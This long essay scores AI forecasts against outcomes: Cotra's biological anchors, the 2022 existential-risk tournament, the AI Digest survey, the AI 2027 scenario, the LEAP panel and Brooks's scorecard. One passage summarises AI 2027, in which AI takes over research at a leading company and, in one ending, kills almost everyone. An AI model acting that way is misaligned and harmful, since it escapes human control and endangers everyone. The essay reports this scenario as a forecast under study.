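Steinhardt ranked his own forecasts about level with the Metaculus crowd's and put Hypermind's last. Two questions are very little basis for a ranking, but he had also published his reasoning, so he could check that too. He had named most of the sources of improvement but forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

### Cotra's model

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a much more careful version of the old calculations based on the computing power of the brain. She asked when somebody could afford to *train* a system as capable as a person, which takes far more computing than running one. The target was "transformative AI", which Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes as powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future".

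The first step estimates the compute needed. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from a central estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. She multiplied this by ten, in case artificial designs are less efficient than brains. The training cost then follows from a formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per second of the system's experience, about 10¹⁶. H, the horizon, is the number of seconds the system must act before it can learn whether it did well. P is the number of adjustable values in the system. The system needs K × P^α rounds of practice, where K and α are estimated from existing systems.

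If training needs 10¹⁵ rounds of one second each, at 10¹⁶ operations per second, it takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹ operations. If each round takes 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, the total is 10³⁸. Cotra's median estimates ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ depending on the horizon (the length of each round), which she called her biggest source of uncertainty.

She used short, medium and long horizons as three of her six "biological anchors". The other three were the computing a person's brain does while growing up, the size of the human genome, and all the computing animal brains did over evolution. She combined the six into one probability distribution that spans more than 20 powers of ten, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. She reserved 10% of the probability for the possibility that all six were far too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

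The second step is to estimate the compute available. This depends on how fast chips get cheaper, how much companies will spend, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the operations needed for the same result. Researchers combine the three into "effective compute", so an algorithm that halves the operations needed counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

The date comes from comparing effective compute with the estimates of how much is needed. As effective compute grows, it exceeds more of those estimates, and the probability of transformative AI rises. Karnofsky gives that probability as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

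### Which inputs were wrong

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* By then most forecasts of human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He found that Cotra had been right about much that critics doubted. AI had improved mainly through more compute, in a fairly smooth and measurable way, and her forecasts of company spending and chip prices were close.

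Cotra's large error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200%, so the same result took a third of the computing a year later. She had relied mostly on one paper, which found that the computing needed to match an old image classifier halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then lowered that rate because she suspected that progress was easier on narrow benchmarks than toward transformative AI. Later research found instead that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones that researchers have largely solved.

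A rough calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and Alexander estimates that human-level AI would take about 10¹² times as many. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the number of years needed is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of that factor.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
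|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| 2.5 times, with only the algorithm rate corrected (5.8 times) | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7 times, the measured rate | 12 | 2032 |

The 2.5 comes from *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 recalculation that Alexander's review draws on. It concerns a later model by Tom Davidson that builds on Cotra's and has similar inputs. Alexander puts the growth projected in both models at 3.6 times, which would give 2042. Either way, most of the error comes from a rate that Cotra said she had spent the least time on.

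Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with the measured growth rates. In the recalculation itself, those rates only move the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research, an assumption acknowledged there as hard to establish. The measured rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain too. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match an existing system fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025, rather than the usual estimate of 3.

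The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that a model this elaborate could depend on just one or two numbers. He worried mainly about chip prices but also mentioned algorithms in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, correctly predicted in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of ranges. Ranges would not have corrected the median, but they would have given early dates more weight.

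Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach has appeared, so Cotra was right about how AI would improve. Yudkowsky was closer on the date, because he argued that AI could arrive before the 2050s in several ways and that there were few reasons for it to take longer.

Cotra's forecast is technically still open, since a median of 2050 cannot be proved wrong in 2026. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, she will have given that less than a 10% chance. One of her model's inputs, however, has already turned out to be wrong. One advantage of publishing a model is that readers can find and replace the wrong number, which they could not do with Minsky's "within a generation".

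Cotra has kept her standing despite the error, and she has continued to check her forecasts in public. She now works at METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), published on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her forecasts from January 2026 already felt "much too conservative".

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other risks to humanity made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their numbers. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made others more accurate.

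Some questions overlapped with Cotra's inputs. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, and the date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The biggest reason was that they expected less spending. They forecast that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, while Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025. By 2023, a training run had already cost more than $35 million. A comment under the 2025 recalculation cites an estimate of $400 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By that estimate, Cotra's forecast was too high by a factor of 2.5 and the superforecasters' was too low by a factor of 11. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their question covered only image recognition.

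By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
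| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In the first round, the superforecasters thought it very unlikely that AI would pass 55% on MATH by 2024, because most hadn't seen the result that raised the top score to 50% that summer. They later raised their forecasts. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a reason "to not underestimate future progress", but both groups still underestimated it. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

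AI reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad, a contest for high-school students, in July 2025. Since the event happened, the Brier scores are:

superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955

domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835

Both scores are very poor, since a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts thought the event almost four times as likely as the other group did, but their score is only a little better because they also considered it very unlikely.

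One question proves very little, though. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 will happen, and the forecaster will score about 0.955 each time one does. If no AI had reached the gold standard, the superforecasters would have beaten the experts, with a score of 0.0005 against 0.0074. A reader who had trusted both groups equally on this question should now see about a 79% chance that the experts had the better view of it. The three benchmarks point the same way, but they add less evidence than three separate tests would, because the same improvements in language models raised all of the scores.

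The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated progress in two climate technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups were further off on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters expected these to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

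The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own field. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

### Baselines and long-run risks

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who gives such an event a sensible 5% chance scores 0.0025 when it does not happen, while a rule that always predicts "no change" gets a perfect score of zero. That rule cannot have done well on the AI benchmarks,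 where scores rose steeply, so the overall result does not mean that expertise about AI is worthless.

The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that it beat a forecast of "no change", but it did not beat the trend rule.

The organizers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run dangers to trust, since people who forecast the next few years well might also forecast the century well. They compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones, so nobody can use this tournament to argue that better forecasters share their view of the risks. With only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, luck accounts for a good part of each person's score and could hide a modest link.

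Participants also seem not to have thought their long-run numbers through. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that this would happen by 2100, even though that allows thirty more years. The experts were even less consistent, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

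## Forecasts made since late 2024, checked against events

Unlike the participants in the 2022 tournament, people who forecast AI from late 2024 onward had seen ChatGPT and could read how badly earlier forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Some allowed for that error and came close, and a few expected too much. Most specialists still expected too little progress, especially in mathematics.

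### The AI Digest survey for 2025

From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest invited the public to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, counted 421 respondents after filtering the data. The respondents were self-selected, and most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. According to Epoch AI, half expected human-level AI by 2030, using the strict definition from the 2016 survey of researchers. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. One might expect a group with these views to overestimate AI.

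| Question | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a strong expert solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking-contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
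| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate, though two of the results are approximate because the RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems and OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The worst benchmark miss was on Cybench. Some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores, and the survey's starting value was outdated, since a US government institute had already measured 45%.

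The FrontierMath forecast of 40% was nearly perfect partly by luck, because it combined two groups of forecasts that had missed in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

The largest error was on revenue. Forecasters predicted annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue times twelve. The starting value used an August figure for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure explains about 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, which few people expected.

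Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would. Both rose. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system, but it was eventually graded as a yes. The three forecasts average a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than always saying 50%, but the average improves to 0.141 if the weapons question is excluded. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI stopped rating it.

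More than a third of those who answered each numerical question also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 86% of the ranges for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld contained the result, compared with only 58% of the ranges for revenue. Respondents were therefore well calibrated on those three benchmarks but overconfident about revenue.

Ajeya Cotra, who had built the biological anchors model, came third of the 421 forecasters. In a review for Planned Obsolescence, she reported overestimating nearly every benchmark and underestimating revenue, which she had predicted would be about $17 billion. She noted that the usual complaint is the opposite, that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be.

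Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted results on the research-related benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy about the near future is little help in judging whose long-range view to believe.

### AI 2027 and its pace of progress

Lifland, one of the survey's organizers, also helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at the leading company in early 2027, speeds up research on its successors, and far surpasses the best people at every mental task within about a year. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

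The authors thought 2027 was one of the most likely single years for this, a weaker claim than saying it would probably happen by then. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15%, 2029 10%, and all later years together 45%. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027, but the cumulative chance does not pass 50% until 2029, the median. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median had been about 2027 when they started writing and had moved later by the time they published. They kept the original date partly because moving the whole story later would have taken a lot of work.

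In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It expressed the results as a "pace of progress", where 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. The basic idea is:

pace = time the scenario allowed for the progress made / time that progress took

For example, in the scenario the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and $500 billion in October, six months after. On that measure, real progress was about 2/6, or 0.33, times as fast as in the scenario.

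Calculating the pace for a benchmark takes one more step, because the score may not have reached the predicted level yet. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. If the predicted rise followed a straight line, the score would have reached 74.5% after 19% of the period (2.5 of the 13 percentage points). The whole period had passed, so progress was about 0.19 times as fast as predicted.

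Across all the quantitative predictions, the group put the pace at roughly 65%. It averaged within each category first and then across categories, which was sensible because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

Some predictions were more accurate. The scenario predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. The group also judged the scenario broadly accurate in describing coding agents that save hours of work but sometimes fail absurdly. The scenario was wrong to predict a gap of three to nine months between the top American companies, since the actual gap was at most about two months.

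In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, partly because of progress in 2026 and partly because it removed old predictions from the calculation. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where reality had lagged furthest behind the predictions. Dropping old checkpoints makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it makes the new figure not directly comparable with the 65%.

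The scenario had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and the authors found no sign of that. Their largest error was on public concern, as measured by a survey. They suspected they had chosen a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* objected that people who work on AI mostly notice others who care about it, so the survey deserved more trust than their impression. The reader has the better argument, because the authors could have picked another measure in 2025, and replacing one after it gives a bad result is a way to excuse a failed forecast.

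### The misdrawn curve

METR's time horizon is the length of a software task, in skilled human working time, that AI completes at a given success rate. By February 2026, the 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published with the scenario. The second figure is lower because the published curve was wrong.

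The group had meant to draw a horizon that doubles again and again, with each doubling taking 15% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the time for all later doublings shrinks so quickly that even infinitely many take a finite time:

d + 0.85d + 0.85²d + … = d / 0.15

The horizon becomes infinite after about 27 months if the first doubling takes four months, and after 40 months if it takes six. Such a curve can produce a date like 2027 even when it starts from very short tasks, but a small change in the starting speed moves the date by a year.

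AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) explains that a programming error applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm, so the published curve rose too fast in 2025 before reaching about the right level at the start of 2027. The curve also did not come from the group's forecasting model. Lifland had planned to replace it with a run of the model but ran out of time.

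Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the scenario's text, had both cited new AI models that matched the curve as evidence for it. The group later replied that the same models would have been ahead of a correct curve, so the error had made its case look weaker than it was. That is a fair point about the evidence available in spring 2025, but the impressive match readers had seen was with a curve drawn by mistake.

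Errors in the model mattered more. Two critics, Peter Johnson and a writer who goes by titotal, found several, and the group paid each of them $500. Fixing these errors, along with some smaller corrections by the group, moved one version's median date for an AI that outperforms the best programmers from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland's personal median had been 2030 all along, because he expected the model to have mistakes he had not found.

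### Moving the date later, then earlier

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had postponed its prediction. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay from 2027 and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group complained that such reports compared its old most likely year with a new median. The complaint is correct, but the group had named its scenario after the most likely year and admits it did not display its old medians prominently.

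It then published a record of when two of the authors had expected AI to match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

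The dates soon moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a less demanding milestone, the automation of programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A much larger change came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

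Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, their model had given this less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

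A surprise of that size should greatly reduce trust in the model. Suppose someone had been 80% sure that the model was sound, and thought that if it was not, such a speed-up had a 40% chance. After the METR report, they should be only about 29% sure:

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.29

The authors say the model was wrong and list possible reasons. Yet one of their new estimates, February 2027, comes from the same model after they discarded every run that did not match METR's findings. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 and deserve more weight. All of these methods depend on recent evidence from one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

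Changing a forecast this sharply can be honest. Forecasters should move a date when they get new evidence, but they should not be able to predict the direction of the next change, because anyone who already expects to postpone a date next year has a reason to postpone it now. Kokotajlo has moved his dates in both directions, which is a good sign. Lifland's median moved earlier at every recorded step from 2021 to April 2025, which suggests that he kept reacting too little to new evidence. He had been giving less weight to early dates because he thought people who expect AI soon are drawn to the field. That selection effect is real, but he seems to have overcorrected for it.

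Changing a forecast's date becomes an excuse when the forecaster can choose afterwards which date counts. If AI automates its own research in 2027, the group will be tempted to cite the scenario, and if that happens in 2030, it can cite its January 2026 forecast. A fair score would use every forecast on record. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI will automate its own research by the end of 2027 at 50% for one year, 20% for the next and 70% for the last. If it does, the Brier scores are 0.25, 0.64 and 0.09, which average 0.33. Someone who quoted only the final forecast would claim 0.09. The group has published its old medians, which makes this kind of scoring possible.

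Its newest forecasts allow a different excuse for a miss. Since August they have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast assumes no "substantial deliberate slowdown". The authors stated this condition in advance, as a fair excuse requires. But before the end of 2027 they should also define "substantial", or they could blame a miss on almost any pause.

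In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many people were making changes they should have made months earlier, and wrote that past predictive failures "are not what is important". Readers need to know how earlier forecasts turned out to judge how much to trust the new date, though setting those failures aside is reasonable when deciding how to prepare, since the danger does not depend on who predicted it.

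### What the LEAP panel expected

Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) are more skeptical of such scenarios. In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. The even-odds date is somewhat later, because the 2050 estimate leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100.

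The panel's short-range forecasts have done badly. On FrontierMath, Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panelists expected less. AI scored about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. At least six months before Todd joined, the self-selected respondents to the AI Digest survey had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, so recognized expertise and more recent information did not help the panel here.

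Its programming forecast failed even faster. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming tasks, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on December 20. A commenter pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together solved three of them. With so few problems, luck could account for much of the jump. The forecast still failed, because it was for the best score achieved.

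The panel could have forecast the time horizon better by using the available trends. When the spring survey opened, AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed.

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That was the trend from 2019 to 2024, but since 2024 the horizon had doubled about every four months. At the faster rate, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of 2026. Todd's forecast of 6 hours seemed on track in October. The panelists may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but extending the recent trend gave a better forecast than any of the three medians.

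The panel has raised its forecasts slightly. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their average expectation for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised theirs more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### The proofs of 2026

Forecasters made their worst errors about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, and in November it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

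A median of 2054 does not mean that they ruled out 2026. If the chance is the same every year and reaches 50% after 30 years, it is about 4% by September 2026 and 7% by the end of 2027:

1 − 0.5^(3/30) ≈ 7%

Todd's 7% for the end of 2027 was therefore no bolder than a simple reading of the researchers' median. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Many people shared that view, which was reasonable in 2025. His 7% gets a Brier score of 0.865 if judged by what AI did, but it will probably score 0.005 under the waiting rule that applies to the LEAP question.

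AI solved hundreds of problems within months, so the researchers had misjudged its general ability in mathematics. A single unlikely event would not have proved that a forecast of 4% or 7% was careless.

Early in 2026 Cotra, who follows AI closely, listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of the year. One was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. That forecast has almost certainly failed. She had given each item about an 80% chance of being right and expected one of the five to be wrong, so a single miss would be consistent with good calibration.

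### Was almost everyone too slow?

Todd's article compares forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public did worst and AI experts did somewhat better, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says he also underestimated progress. Results fell within his stated ranges for three of his five formal forecasts, and AI far exceeded the other two.

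The timing of Todd's comparison favors his conclusion. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and he checked them in October. By then AI could already have passed a forecast that was too low, but nobody could yet show that a forecast was too high. Suppose that, of ten forecasts of a December score, five are too low and five are too high. If AI has passed four of the low ones by October, an observer would find four forecasts that were too low and none that were too high. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may be too high, but an early check cannot confirm that.

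This cannot explain the largest misses, because no later result can make those forecasts look too high. AI came within three points of Todd's 2030 forecast for FrontierMath more than three years early, and it passed the median expert's 2030 forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro within weeks.

The choice of forecasters matters more. When the AI Digest respondents' forecasts were scored at their deadline, the median was too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and nearly exact on two. Cotra's forecasts were too high on almost all of them, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred. "Almost everyone" therefore describes the panels of experts and superforecasters well, but not the people who had expected rapid progress and thought hardest about specific benchmarks.

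Several of the misses overlap, as the benchmarks in the 2022 tournament did, because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the open problems all require skill in mathematics and programming.

The record of company leaders depends on which forecasts are counted. Todd's verdict that they have been "only a little" too optimistic fits Amodei's forecast about computer code, if judged by the leading companies. Anthropic's much bolder forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is still open, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%. If powerful AI arrives several years later than forecast, Todd's verdict will be hard to defend.

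Forecasts of adoption were also too low, but by less. Most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Revenue forecasts missed by more. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

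Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Forecasters deserve little credit for this, though, because simply predicting no change would have been just as accurate.

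## Public scorecards and whether they change whom people believe

The AI Futures Project graded its scenario within a year of publishing it. Few forecasters check their own work on a fixed schedule, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks does. On January 1, 2018, he published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050.

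### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks gave each prediction one or more of three labels: "by" a given year, "no earlier than" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. When a year arrives, he marks the date as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic, and he never changes the original wording. After eight years, Brooks concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that his predictions had "held up pretty well" but were a little too optimistic overall.

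The company executives Brooks was arguing with did worse than he did. He keeps a chart of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that they had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the start of 2026, and by his count none of those had come true.

The format helps him, though. About four fifths of his dates are "no earlier than" or "not in my lifetime", and these forecasts fail only if the event happens too soon. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he counts the forecast as accurate, but he could have said "no earlier than 2020" and still been right. His "by" forecasts fail if the event happens too late, and some have, including his forecast that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026.

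In January 2025 Brooks added a grade called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened early but are not quite what companies promised. The main case is his prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that lets riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like such a service, "8 years earlier than I predicted". But he has not marked the prediction wrong, because remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do.

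During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco intersections while they waited for staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. Brooks thinks the cars need help from staff every few miles, but the companies do not advertise the rate. The anonymous commenters sashank_1509 and benreesman (2025) thought Waymo deserved more credit, and one said Brooks's standard was so ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it.

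Brooks has since weakened his own defense. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in the summer of 2026, he graded seven more dates early, which left 19 predictions open. One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He agreed to count services like Waymo's for that prediction, even though they use remote staff. By the same definition, his 2032 prediction has already failed, but he left it open.

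Brooks's grade for another forecast is also disputed. He predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he claims success because of large language models. One commenter replied that language models are deep learning, only bigger. Brooks's own account supports the objection, since he describes them as the same kind of network with many more layers. He also admits that in 2018 he had no idea what the big thing would be.

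Some of Brooks's boldest remarks are not in his scorecard. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not "on a path to becoming a real service" in driverless taxis, but by November it was running cars without supervisors in eight cities. Press attention to the scorecard also publicized another ungraded remark. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported on the scorecard and quoted him as saying that another AI winter may be "just around the corner". That winter has not come, but the remark cannot be graded because it says "may" and gives no date.

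### Two organizations that grade themselves

Each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

The authors grade their own predictions and publish a short reason for each verdict. They rightly tell readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. Their 2025 predictions produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 45% if each counts as half a hit.

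They are strict about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019 and have not changed that grade, even though chips were at the center of US export controls by 2022.

The success rate is hard to judge because the predictions carry no probabilities. If well-informed outsiders would have given each one a 25% chance, about 17 of the 69 should have come true, so 33 is an excellent result. If they would have said 50%, 34 or 35 should have come true, and the authors did no better than the outsiders. The authors say most of their predictions are about unlikely events, but nobody recorded the odds at the time.

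Metaculus collected probabilities, and a few years ago its staff analyzed 64 yes/no questions about AI and 88 questions with a number or date as the answer. They scored the 88 questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which treats one numerical question as many yes/no questions ("Will it be below 10? Below 11?") and averages their Brier scores.

| Forecast | Yes/no questions | Numerical questions |
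|---|---|---|
| Median of the community | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Forecast weighted by past accuracy | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline (50%, or an even spread over the range) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

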